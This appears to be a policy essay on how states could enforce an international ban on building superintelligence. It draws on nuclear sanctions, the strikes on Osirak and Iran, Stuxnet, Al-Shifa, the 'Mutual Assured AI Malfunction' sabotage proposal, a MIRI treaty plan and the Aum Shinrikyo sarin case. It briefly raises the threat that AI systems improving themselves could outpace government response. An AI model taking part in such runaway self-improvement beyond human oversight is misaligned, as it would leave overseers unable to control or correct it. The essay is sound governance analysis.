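A founder who already owns the chips still has to keep them in some country. If that country's government objects to the project, its police can raid the building that houses them. If the government protects the project, or wants the forbidden model for itself, other countries have to change its mind or act without its consent. They have tried both on governments seeking nuclear weapons, using sanctions, inducements, sabotage and air strikes.

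### The governments that sanctions deterred

Nuclear sanctions look like a failure if judged by the countries they have targeted. The United States has long experience of sanctioning Iran, Iraq and North Korea for illicit nuclear work (Highsmith 2023, Carnegie Endowment). North Korea now has nuclear weapons, Iran has enriched uranium close to weapons grade, and Iraq disarmed only after losing a war.

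The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks the list is misleading. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, along with every American attempt he could find to use sanctions against a nuclear programme. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions believable. Since then, he finds, the threat has deterred states that relied on the United States for trade and military protection from starting programmes, though sanctions have not halted programmes already under way. The governments that went ahead were isolated and had less to lose, so they were the ones Washington ended up punishing.

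Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 14 of those 15 but none of the other five. The United States sanctions the six that go ahead, and one of them gives up. A historian who studies only the sanctions imposed will find one success in six, or 17%, although threats and sanctions together stopped 15 of the 20 governments.

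Dependence may not fully explain why American allies did without nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States renewed its promises to defend allies that did not build them, as Robichaud describes in Asterisk. An ally with an American guarantee had more to lose from sanctions and also less need for a bomb, so the two effects are hard to separate. Few countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so there is little data for statistical analysis.

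### South Korea and Taiwan

Both governments that Miller examines in detail began work on nuclear weapons before the American threat was credible and stopped when it became credible. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee soon began secret work towards a bomb. He arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. American officials warned him that the purchase would endanger the alliance and the loans for South Korea's next nuclear power station. South Korea cancelled the order in early 1976.

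Taiwan was harder to stop. It had begun its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and bought a Canadian research reactor of the type that made the plutonium for India's test. Under American pressure in 1976 and 1977, it promised to give up plutonium extraction, but some of the work continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Taiwan then shut down the reactor at Washington's insistence.

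Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons and for fuel for the power stations that produced much of its electricity, so it gave way each time Washington confronted it. Between confrontations, it still broke its promise. The second confrontation succeeded because an informant had told the Americans what to demand.

### Pakistan, North Korea and Libya

Pakistan needed American help, but the United States twice eased its pressure when it needed Pakistan's help. It cut off most aid in April 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for arms to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the United States offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years. Aid stopped again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, by which time Pakistan could build a bomb. Pakistan tested several in 1998 and incurred new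 sanctions, most of which the United States lifted after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

An AI treaty could have the same difficulty with any country that its leading members depend on too much to risk offending. Examples include countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and countries with cheap power and large data centres that American companies already rent.

North Korea had little trade with the United States to lose, and China supplied much of its food and fuel. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, but it then suspended the decision and negotiated. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, according to Miller's commentary *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Center for a New American Security, 2019). North Korea broke the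 spirit of the deal by secretly starting to enrich uranium with help from the Khan network, but Miller points out that Washington had already delayed the benefits it promised, including sanctions relief.

The agreement collapsed in late 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next January and tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN Security Council then imposed its own sanctions. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *From Crisis to Opportunity*, conclude that pressure on North Korea had some limited success when it came with economic and political incentives. By 2018, Miller and most other nuclear experts thought it was too late to persuade the country to give up its weapons, according to a discussion of his work published by ISSF, a forum for international security scholars.

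Libya did give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi's government approached Britain about them. The seizure of the centrifuge parts on the BBC China that October made denial difficult, and in December Libya renounced the programmes. Supporters of the war credit the invasion. Others point out that Libya had offered to discuss its weapons with the United States in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade it, and that it badly wanted to end the sanctions imposed over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland. These pressures overlapped, so nobody can say which was decisive. Libya also had less to give up than Pakistan or North Korea, since it had never enriched any uranium.

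In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was killed that October. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons. Miller lists Libya among several cases in which the United States punished governments that had limited their programmes. Sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after Iraq had dismantled its weapons, and in 2018 the United States abandoned its nuclear agreement with Iran although the evidence showed that Iran was complying.

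These episodes weaken future threats. Suppose a government believes it has a 90% chance of facing sanctions if it keeps its programme and a 60% chance if it stops. Stopping then reduces its expected loss from sanctions by only a third, however harsh they are. Miller recommends that presidents involve Congress earlier, deliver relief quickly and stop tying it to unrelated disputes. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to find such deals harder to make and keep, and to have to offer more in return.

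### Osirak and Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha in Iraq, before it could start operating. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack did more harm than good. She writes that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm plan to do so, and that the reactor was poorly suited to the purpose. After the attack, Saddam Hussein committed far more money and people to a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors later failed to notice at Tuwaitha.

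Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. The historians Hal Brands and David Palkki found in Iraqi records captured after 2003 that Saddam had already wanted nuclear weapons before the attack, for use in a confrontation with Israel. If so, the bombing did not create his ambition.

Both sides may be right, because the attack closed one route to a bomb and made Iraq try harder on another. Nobody can know whether Israel gained time, because that depends on what Iraq would have done with a reactor that French technicians and IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Iraq's secret programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, so Israel could not have counted on stopping it. Syria is not known to have replaced the reactor that Israel attacked in 2007, although the civil war that began in 2011 may also explain that. Petrovics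 (2021), in *The Right Tool*, therefore weighs both the chance that each measure against a nuclear programme will succeed and the dangerous reactions it may provoke.

Governments rarely use bombing to enforce limits on weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked or seriously considered attacking nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. An attack was more likely if the two countries had already fought each other, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. On that evidence, a foreign government is unlikely to bomb an AI laboratory in a friendly democracy, even if the laboratory's work is as dangerous as a hostile autocracy's.

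Sabotage carries less risk of war. In 2009 and 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines. Journalists traced the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has formally admitted responsibility. The operation killed nobody, and for months the Iranians apparently did not understand why their equipment was failing. But security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered and then grew. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

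The 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States later abandoned, had a larger effect. It limited Iran to about 200 kg of low-enriched uranium, and inspectors confirmed that Iran had shipped out or diluted the excess. By June 2025, Iran's stock was nearly 50 times that limit.

### The strikes on Iran and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

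Before the bombing, the IAEA had a good account of Iran's enriched uranium. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,875 kg when the bombing began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%, close to the 90% usually considered weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Those 440.9 kg amount to more than ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's measure of roughly how much material could be enough for a bomb. Since the attacks, the agency has been unable to say how much enriched uranium Iran has, what form it is in or where it is.

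Most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In March 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance a month earlier, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

Diplomacy has not restored the inspections. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September it signed an agreement with the agency in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but it cancelled the agreement in November, after the Security Council had reinstated six resolutions that require Iran to stop enrichment. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear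 Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) reported that the IAEA's assessment of the nuclear programme had hardly changed after three months of war.

In early June inspectors visited the Bushehr power station. They did not get into Iran's other declared facilities, including those that the 2025 attacks had left undamaged.

On 18 June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. The draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions, but not to end them permanently, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). On 8 July American forces struck 80 Iranian targets and President Trump declared the ceasefire over. Ten days later Iran said it had stopped carrying out the memorandum. In August the negotiating period expired and Washington announced new sanctions, according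 to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that inspectors had seen none of Iran's declared facilities since June. They also rejected safety as a reason for the delay, because the agency had found no technical obstacle to visiting the damaged sites (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). In October the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, appealed to the Security Council for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

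Talks had resumed by early November, and Trump suggested they could avert another round of fighting, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). Iran still refused to send its uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). On 13 November the IAEA reported that it still did not know the new Isfahan plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material.

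The bombing set back Iran's nuclear programme. Iranian officials say the damage has stopped all enrichment, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. But the inspectors who could have confirmed this lost their access because of the attacks. A government that bombed a declared data centre might likewise destroy the chips inside and lose track of all the others in the country. It would also be in a worse position than Israel and the United States are with Iran, since copying model weights is much easier than moving 440 kg of uranium.

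### Al-Shifa

Governments can also attack the wrong building. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. American officials said the factory was linked to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and to the production of nerve agent. Their main physical evidence was a chemical used to make VX, which a laboratory had found in soil that an agent collected near the factory.

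The factory made medicines, reportedly a large share of Sudan's supply. Critics asked whether the sample came from the factory's own land, who had handled it and whether the laboratory had identified the chemical correctly. Some American intelligence analysts had also expressed doubts. Sudan asked the UN to investigate, but the United States opposed an investigation and never released the sample for independent testing. American officials have continued to defend the decision to attack. Outsiders have found no convincing evidence that the factory made weapons, and the missiles destroyed much of what an inspector could have examined.

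Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody could have requested a challenge inspection. An AI treaty would also provide no inspections in countries that hadn't joined, and the temptation to act on weak evidence would be greater. If a government puts the harm from missing a real superintelligence project at 1,000 and the harm from bombing an innocent site at 10, attacking would minimise expected harm whenever the probability that the site houses such a project exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. A government that followed this rule could destroy 99 innocent data centres for each real project and still think it had acted reasonably, but the countries it attacked would disagree, and some of them might have nuclear weapons.

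### Deterring states by threatening to sabotage their AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang say they think the great powers already face such a threat from one another. If one state raced to build superintelligence, they argue, it would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the result or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected sabotage would not try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

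Rivals can only sabotage AI projects they can detect, and Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they may miss the most important advances or imagine ones that have not happened. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't reveal a better training method. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using spies and hackers as well as satellites, and want states to make their data centres more transparent to each other. Espionage would probably reveal a good deal about a company with thousands of employees. But American analysts knew where Israel's Dimona reactor was for years without agreeing on whether Israel had decided to build a bomb. Arnold's objection has also grown stronger since Anthropic disclosed how much of its recent progress came from better algorithms, which are harder to detect than new buildings.

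The project also has to be vulnerable. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford doubts that an attacker could be confident of stopping it. A developer can keep copies of a partly trained model and continue elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, and describe options ranging from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking data centres. A data centre is certainly an easier target than a plant inside a mountain, but it is less clear how long the damage would last. Iran recovered from Stuxnet, and xAI needed only 122 days to install 100,000 chips, so one attack on a rich state might gain its rivals a few months.

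It is harder still to establish whether anyone would believe the threat. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2025 that nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, over a danger that may be uncertain, and risk war with a nuclear-armed rival. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce the risk by having states announce in advance which steps would follow which provocations, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

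Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Iraq, Syria, Iran and Sudan had no nuclear weapons when foreign forces attacked their sites, so those attacks are weak evidence of whether the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres. Covert sabotage is more plausible because the attacker can deny it, but a state that never admits to sabotage will find it harder to use as a warning.

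Finally, states need time to act. The most dangerous stage may come when AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves, which critics fear could happen faster than governments can meet, agree on the evidence and choose a response. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states define their thresholds and prepare cyberattacks on data centres beforehand. This would shorten the response, but it would not help a government that discovered the project late. A faster response would also leave less time to check whether the evidence was stronger than the soil sample from Khartoum.

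MAIM is therefore more likely to make the United States and China cautious than to reliably stop a project. If each side thought the other had even a 30% chance of wrecking one of its $50 billion data centres, both would have a reason to negotiate. But a state that expected its project to bring permanent dominance might accept that risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the threat of sabotage to deter everyone. For terrorists and small hostile states, they instead propose tighter control of chips and model weights. A small group with one data centre and no air defences would be the easiest target to sabotage, but only if a government knew where it was. Until a government locates the group, the threat can influence it only through its host country.

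### A plan for countries outside the treaty

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed treaty would first offer inducements to countries that refuse to join. Members could use the treaty's supervised computing centres for beneficial AI applications, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring. That cost matters most to small countries, which have little intelligence capacity of their own.

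Countries that stayed out of the treaty would be unable to buy advanced chips or the machines to make them, and members could ban imports of AI services from those countries. If that failed, members would turn to wider trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. The treaty would bar members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or equipping forbidden research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. It would also pay for former AI developers to take up safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

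Any state that made credible progress towards superintelligence, member or not, would face escalating "protective actions", starting with sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy the hardware while trying to limit harm to others.

Supervised computing is a better inducement than the civilian nuclear technology the United States shared in the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme. That technology helped some countries acquire the means to make bomb material. A country that rents time on somebody else's computers acquires no chips, and the owner can cut off its access in seconds. A country that previously had little to lose would also come to depend on that access, and this kind of dependence made the threats Miller studied effective. However, countries may not want to rely on computers that Washington and Beijing can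 switch off.

The proposed AI treaty also draws on the case of North Korea, which was able to keep its reactor and plutonium when it left the NPT. A country leaving the AI treaty would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the protective actions would still apply to it afterwards. Members could feasibly enforce that rule against a small country, but if the United States or China left, no remaining member could easily make it hand over its chips.

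The cases of North Korea and Iran illustrate the plan's weaknesses more than they support it, although the team cites them as good examples of how the world can deal with countries that defy a limit. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and Iran's uranium is unaccounted for after years of sabotage and two rounds of air strikes. South Korea and Taiwan are more encouraging precedents, because the threat of losing American support changed their policies without the use of force.

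The plan depends most on who joins. If the United States, China and their main suppliers all joined, almost every country with many advanced chips would depend on at least one of them. If only the American side joined, a country under pressure could turn to China for trade and chips, as North Korea did for food and fuel. The team acknowledges that if members doubted they could stop an outsider, those with their own chips might leave the treaty and join the AI race.

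### A country that shelters the laboratory

A government might protect a small group for money, for a share of the model or because it resents the treaty. If money is the only attraction, the threat of sanctions should usually be enough to deter it. Suppose the group brings the country $100 million in rent, taxes and bribes, and sanctions would cost the country $5 billion. If the government thinks there is a 10% chance of sanctions, its expected loss is $500 million, five times the gain. But if the government expects a share in superintelligence to make the country a great power, its calculation looks much more like the founder's.

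Pressure on one host state can push a group to another that is harder to influence. Sudan expelled Osama bin Laden in 1996 under pressure from the United States and others. He went to Afghanistan, where the Taliban soon took power and protected him. The Taliban had little trade and few allies to lose, and UN sanctions from 1999 did not persuade them to hand him over. They lost power only when the United States invaded after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

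An AI group might follow the same path from a dependent host to an isolated one. It would have a harder time there, because the most isolated countries tend to lack reliable electricity, access to chips and places where well-paid researchers want to live. Moving would also take time and give intelligence services another chance to find the hardware. The safest protector would be a great power, which other countries cannot easily sanction and would not risk bombing. Miller's threats and MIRI's escalating actions would not give those countries much influence over a great power, so they would be left with negotiation and the uncertain threat of sabotage.

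### A country that cannot see it

Many governments would not know that a laboratory was on their soil. Threatening them might make them search harder, but it achieves little by itself because a government can't stop a project it hasn't noticed. In April 2004, after the Khan network collapsed, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some governments have been slow to comply, often because they lack the staff or money. A similar duty to register chip clusters would require the kind of technical help and cost-sharing that MIRI proposes, which poorer countries would need before the first suspected site appeared.

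Other countries would also have to share what they knew. A government would at first deny that the laboratory existed whether it was unaware of it or protecting the group, and its response to a specific address would help show which was true. West Germany took years to act on warnings about the Rabta plant, which would be far too slow for a training run that might last 12 days. Other countries could first ask the government to cut the building's power while its police obtained a warrant. That would interrupt the training and preserve the evidence, and officials could restore power the same day if the tip was wrong.

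## Aum Shinrikyo: a rich private group the police did not stop in time

By November 1994 Japan's police had a suspect, an address and laboratory evidence of nerve agent, but they took four months to arrange a search. On 20 March 1995, two days before the search was planned, members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. More than 6,000 people fell ill and 14 died, the last in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Aum is the closest precedent for a small group that defies a limit on AI, because it was private and rich, employed trained scientists and operated in a stable democracy.

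### A registered religion with a billion dollars

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher, gave Aum its name in 1987. Two years later the Tokyo government recognised it as a religious corporation, which brought large tax breaks and considerable protection from investigation. Japanese law barred officials from investigating a recognised group's religious activities, and officials took that to include almost everything it did, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Police could still investigate crimes, but Japanese officials told the subcommittee's staff that this was close to impossible in practice.

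Aum's assets grew from less than 430 million yen (about $4.3 million) in 1989 to more than 100 billion yen (about $1 billion) in 1995. Followers handed over their savings and sometimes their homes. The group also ran computer shops, noodle restaurants and a tea plantation in Sri Lanka, and one Japanese community apparently paid it $9.2 million to leave. Aum controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and used front companies to buy chemicals.

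By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and several times as many abroad, mostly in Russia. It recruited physicists, chemists and doctors from leading universities. Its chief chemist reportedly joined because its laboratories were better than his university's. The Senate subcommittee found that Aum's "ministry" of science had more than 300 members.

Very few of these people knew about the attacks. Philipp Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that roughly a dozen leaders carried out the crimes, while many of the weapons facilities' staff probably did not know what the facilities were for. Each crime also made it harder for the leaders to leave, because they could no longer go to the police without confessing. At the illustrative reporting rate used earlier, 1% per person per year, a dozen people would have only a 45% chance of being exposed over five years.

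### Nine warnings

| Date | Warning | Who knew | Why no search came in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer for members' families vanished with his wife and baby | Kanagawa police | They did not get to the bottom of it, despite a follower's tip |
| June 1993 | About 100 people complained of fumes from an Aum building in Tokyo | Police, who took samples | Nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack |
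| 27 June 1994 | Sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto and fatally injured an eighth | Nagano police | They suspected a local resident |
| 9 July 1994 | A strong smell spread near Aum's compound in Yamanashi | Police called to the scene | Aum refused them entry and they dropped the matter |
| August 1994 | A judge hearing a case against Aum was among the Matsumoto casualties, and an Aum affiliate had bought suspicious chemicals | Nagano police, then the National Police Agency | The evidence was circumstantial, and several forces shared it |
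| 16 November 1994 | Soil from near the compound contained traces of sarin | National Police Agency | Officials feared for their officers and could not agree on a date |
| 1 January 1995 | The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the soil result on its front page | The public | Police were still preparing |
| February 1995 | Aum kidnapped a notary's office manager in Tokyo, who died | Tokyo police | They planned a raid for 22 March |
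| March 1995 | A tip suggested Aum might try to disrupt the investigation | The national police chief | It arrived shortly before the attack |

Much of this chronology comes from Takashi Kakimi, who ran the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau at the time and published a book about the case in 2025. According to a review of the book, *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, police first heard about the smell near the compound on 9 July 1994, but the complaint did not reach the national agency until the end of September. The agency ordered soil samples on 7 October and had the result 40 days later.

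The agency then hesitated for another 124 days. Only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces had jurisdiction over crimes linked to Aum, and the agency wanted Tokyo's much larger force to take part. It also needed protective clothing from the military and had to consult prosecutors. Japan had no law against possessing sarin at the time, so the police could not bring charges based on traces in the soil alone. The kidnapping in February gave the Tokyo police a case, and the search warrant named that crime.

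That explains some of the delay, but police had plenty of ordinary crimes to pursue. In November 1994, the month of the soil result, they arrested followers on suspicion of burgling the electronics company NEC. In Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, Kakimi accepts that police could have searched before they finished investigating, because they already suspected that Aum had sarin.

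Senior officers had not imagined what Aum might do with it, either. "We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025). *The lessons learned from the Tokyo subway sarin gas terrorist attack* (Kobayashi, 2025) argues that the police could collect and analyse intelligence well enough, but their leaders never gave the intelligence department a clear request about Aum. In January 1995 at least one outsider, the American analyst Kyle Olson, concluded that unnamed terrorists had used the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next. American agencies had missed Aum altogether, although it had an office in New York. One senior official told the Senate subcommittee, "They weren't on our radar screen."

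Aum knew more about the police than the police knew about Aum. Six of its followers were in the Tokyo police, and Senate staff saw documents indicating that members of the armed forces had leaked the plan for the raid. Aum's leaders apparently decided to attack the subway to divert the police and gain time to destroy evidence. Takaji Kunimatsu, then head of the National Police Agency, later said in an interview reproduced by CESNUR, a centre that studies new religions, that he had received the tip about a possible disruption.

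People who worked on the case still disagree about whether they could have prevented the attack. One investigator interviewed for the review said nobody could have foreseen it. A lawyer for the victims says it was preventable, and the reviewer wishes police had raided Aum as soon as they had the soil result. The reviewer is probably right, though a raid in November would have been dangerous because Aum still had a stock of sarin and the officers had no protective clothing.

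### Tacit skill and the weapons that failed

Before it focused on sarin, Aum spent years and millions of dollars on biological weapons. It tried repeatedly to use them but is not known to have harmed anyone with them. The best evidence on why these attacks failed comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a revised Center for a New American Security study based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row.

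One explanation is a lack of tacit skill, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. The head of Aum's biological work had a doctoral-level education, but in a different branch of biology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while trained chemists would have found nerve agent work more familiar, according to the Center for New American Security's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

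Bleek, who helped with the early research for the study, thinks the biological programme had so many weaknesses that fixing one would not have saved it. Its staff were careless and inexperienced, and the group did not stick with technical problems for long. The leaders running the projects also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. A more competent group with the same money might have done better, so Aum's failure does not show how well the need for tacit skill, on its own, keeps groups from making biological weapons.

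The only other known private attempt of this kind came in 2001, when somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on the disease for many years. Ivins killed himself before he could be tried, and a scientific panel later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, one experienced specialist succeeded where a billion-dollar organisation had failed, which suggests that money does not make up for a lack of expertise. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but Libya also had trouble with the centrifuges it bought from the Khan network.

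### What the police achieved by accident

Danzig and colleagues call the policing of Aum "remarkably lax", but they find that it disrupted the weapons work several times. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed the biological work in 1992. The arrests may not explain the whole delay, since Bleek attributes the timing of the restart mainly to Asahara's whims.

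Aum apparently destroyed the vehicle it had used in the Matsumoto attack after police came to the compound's gate in July 1994 because of a smell nearby. According to the Senate subcommittee, this left Aum without its only tested equipment the following March and may have influenced how it attacked the subway. Aum got rid of most of its sarin after the Yomiuri report of 1 January, so when members learned of the raid they had to make more in a hurry, and the new batch was of poor quality. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that a better batch, properly spread, could have killed tens of thousands.

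Aum's incompetence therefore saved more lives than its fear of the police, though that fear saved many on 20 March. The police had little to do with the failure of the biological weapons, because they never discovered the programme while it was running. The sarin was of poor quality both because Aum rushed to make it before an expected police raid and because Aum made mistakes. But the expected raid also prompted the attack, and nobody knows whether Aum would otherwise have waited and struck later with a larger stock.

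Once the police acted, they had ample capacity. Between 23 March and early September 1995, they carried out more than 500 raids at about 300 places and arrested 398 followers. On 5 May, members tried and failed to carry out another gas attack, this time at Shinjuku station, and Asahara avoided capture until 16 May. Between 80% and 90% of Aum's members left after the arrests, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

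### New laws

Japan's parliament soon closed the legal gaps that had slowed the police. In April 1995 it made producing or possessing sarin a crime, and in September Japan ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. A Tokyo court ordered Aum's religious corporation to dissolve that October. In December parliament gave officials more power to question religious bodies and see their accounts, and in 1996 it allowed local police forces to pursue organised crime outside their own areas.

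In 1997 a Japanese government panel declined to outlaw Aum under an anti-subversion law, according to History of War's *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation*. A 1999 law instead put groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder under surveillance and let officials inspect their premises. Aum's successors are still subject to it. Twenty-five years after the attack, the largest of them, Aleph, was attracting more than 100 new members a year, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*.

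Kobayashi also credits later intelligence reforms, including the National Security Council, and suggests that the absence of another attack on this scale is evidence that they work. This evidence is weak, because Japan had no such attack before 1995 either, and the council was only set up in 2013.

### How an AI group would differ

Aum was easy to find. It had a registered name, a known compound and angry neighbours, and most of the delay came after the police had begun to suspect it. Authorities who discovered an undeclared data centre could lose just as much time if they had to agree on who should search it and for what offence. In the 124 days between the soil result and the attack, a group with 1,000 H100s could complete ten consecutive training runs, each of which could break the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues. A law against holding an unregistered cluster would give police grounds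 for a warrant as soon as they found the chips, and a national unit could carry out the search without protection against nerve agent.

**Rare goods.** Aum could buy the materials for its chemical weapons on the open market because they had ordinary uses. An AI group needs advanced chips, which come from far fewer suppliers. An organisation as rich as Aum could afford them. Japanese newspapers, citing the police, reported that Aum's computer business paid a Taiwanese company about $300 million for computers and parts over three years, which equals the chip budget of the AI group in the earlier examples.

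Aum's mistakes produced smells, dead plants and contaminated soil, and the group killed people in Matsumoto nine months before the subway attack. An AI developer can delete the bad model from a failed training run without anyone nearby noticing. Authorities should therefore expect fewer warnings than the Japanese police had, and would need to act on weaker ones.

Training a large model also takes skill learned through practice, but thousands of people have acquired it in lawful jobs, and a rich group could hire some of them. Staff can measure a model's progress as it trains, so managers would find it harder to fool the group's founder than Aum's leaders found it to fool Asahara. If AI systems take over more of the research, a lack of experience would be even less of a barrier.

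Aum's leaders wanted to bring about the end of the world, so the threat of prison could do little to deter them. An AI developer that sincerely believes its model will cure diseases or make everyone richer has more to lose and might obey a limit it disliked. But it would also attract investors, staff and political allies much more easily than a violent sect, and officials may be as reluctant to raid an admired company as the Japanese police were to raid a religion.

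Unlike Aum, which hid its weapons work from the start, the developer would probably have worked in the open until the limit took effect. By then officials could know its addresses, its researchers and roughly how many chips it owned, and they could inspect it on the first day of the ban. They would have to keep the inspection date secret, however, because a developer that learned of it could copy its model weights elsewhere, much as Aum struck first when it learned of the police raid.

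## What a small AI group needs and where it can be stopped

Unlike an established developer, which would already have chips, staff and a model, a small group founded to defy a limit would first have to collect money, chips or rented computing, electricity, researchers and know-how. It would probably also want an existing model to build on. Most of these come from outsiders, who could refuse to help or report the group to the authorities. Several lawful laboratories show how much a few dozen people can collect when nobody objects.

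### Small laboratories with large budgets

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. Its only goal is to build a safe superintelligence, and it raised its first $1 billion within about three months. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion without earning any revenue, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 智东西. The site found 33 people on LinkedIn listing SSI as their employer, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the staff at over 50. With 50 employees, $7 billion is $140 million per employee.

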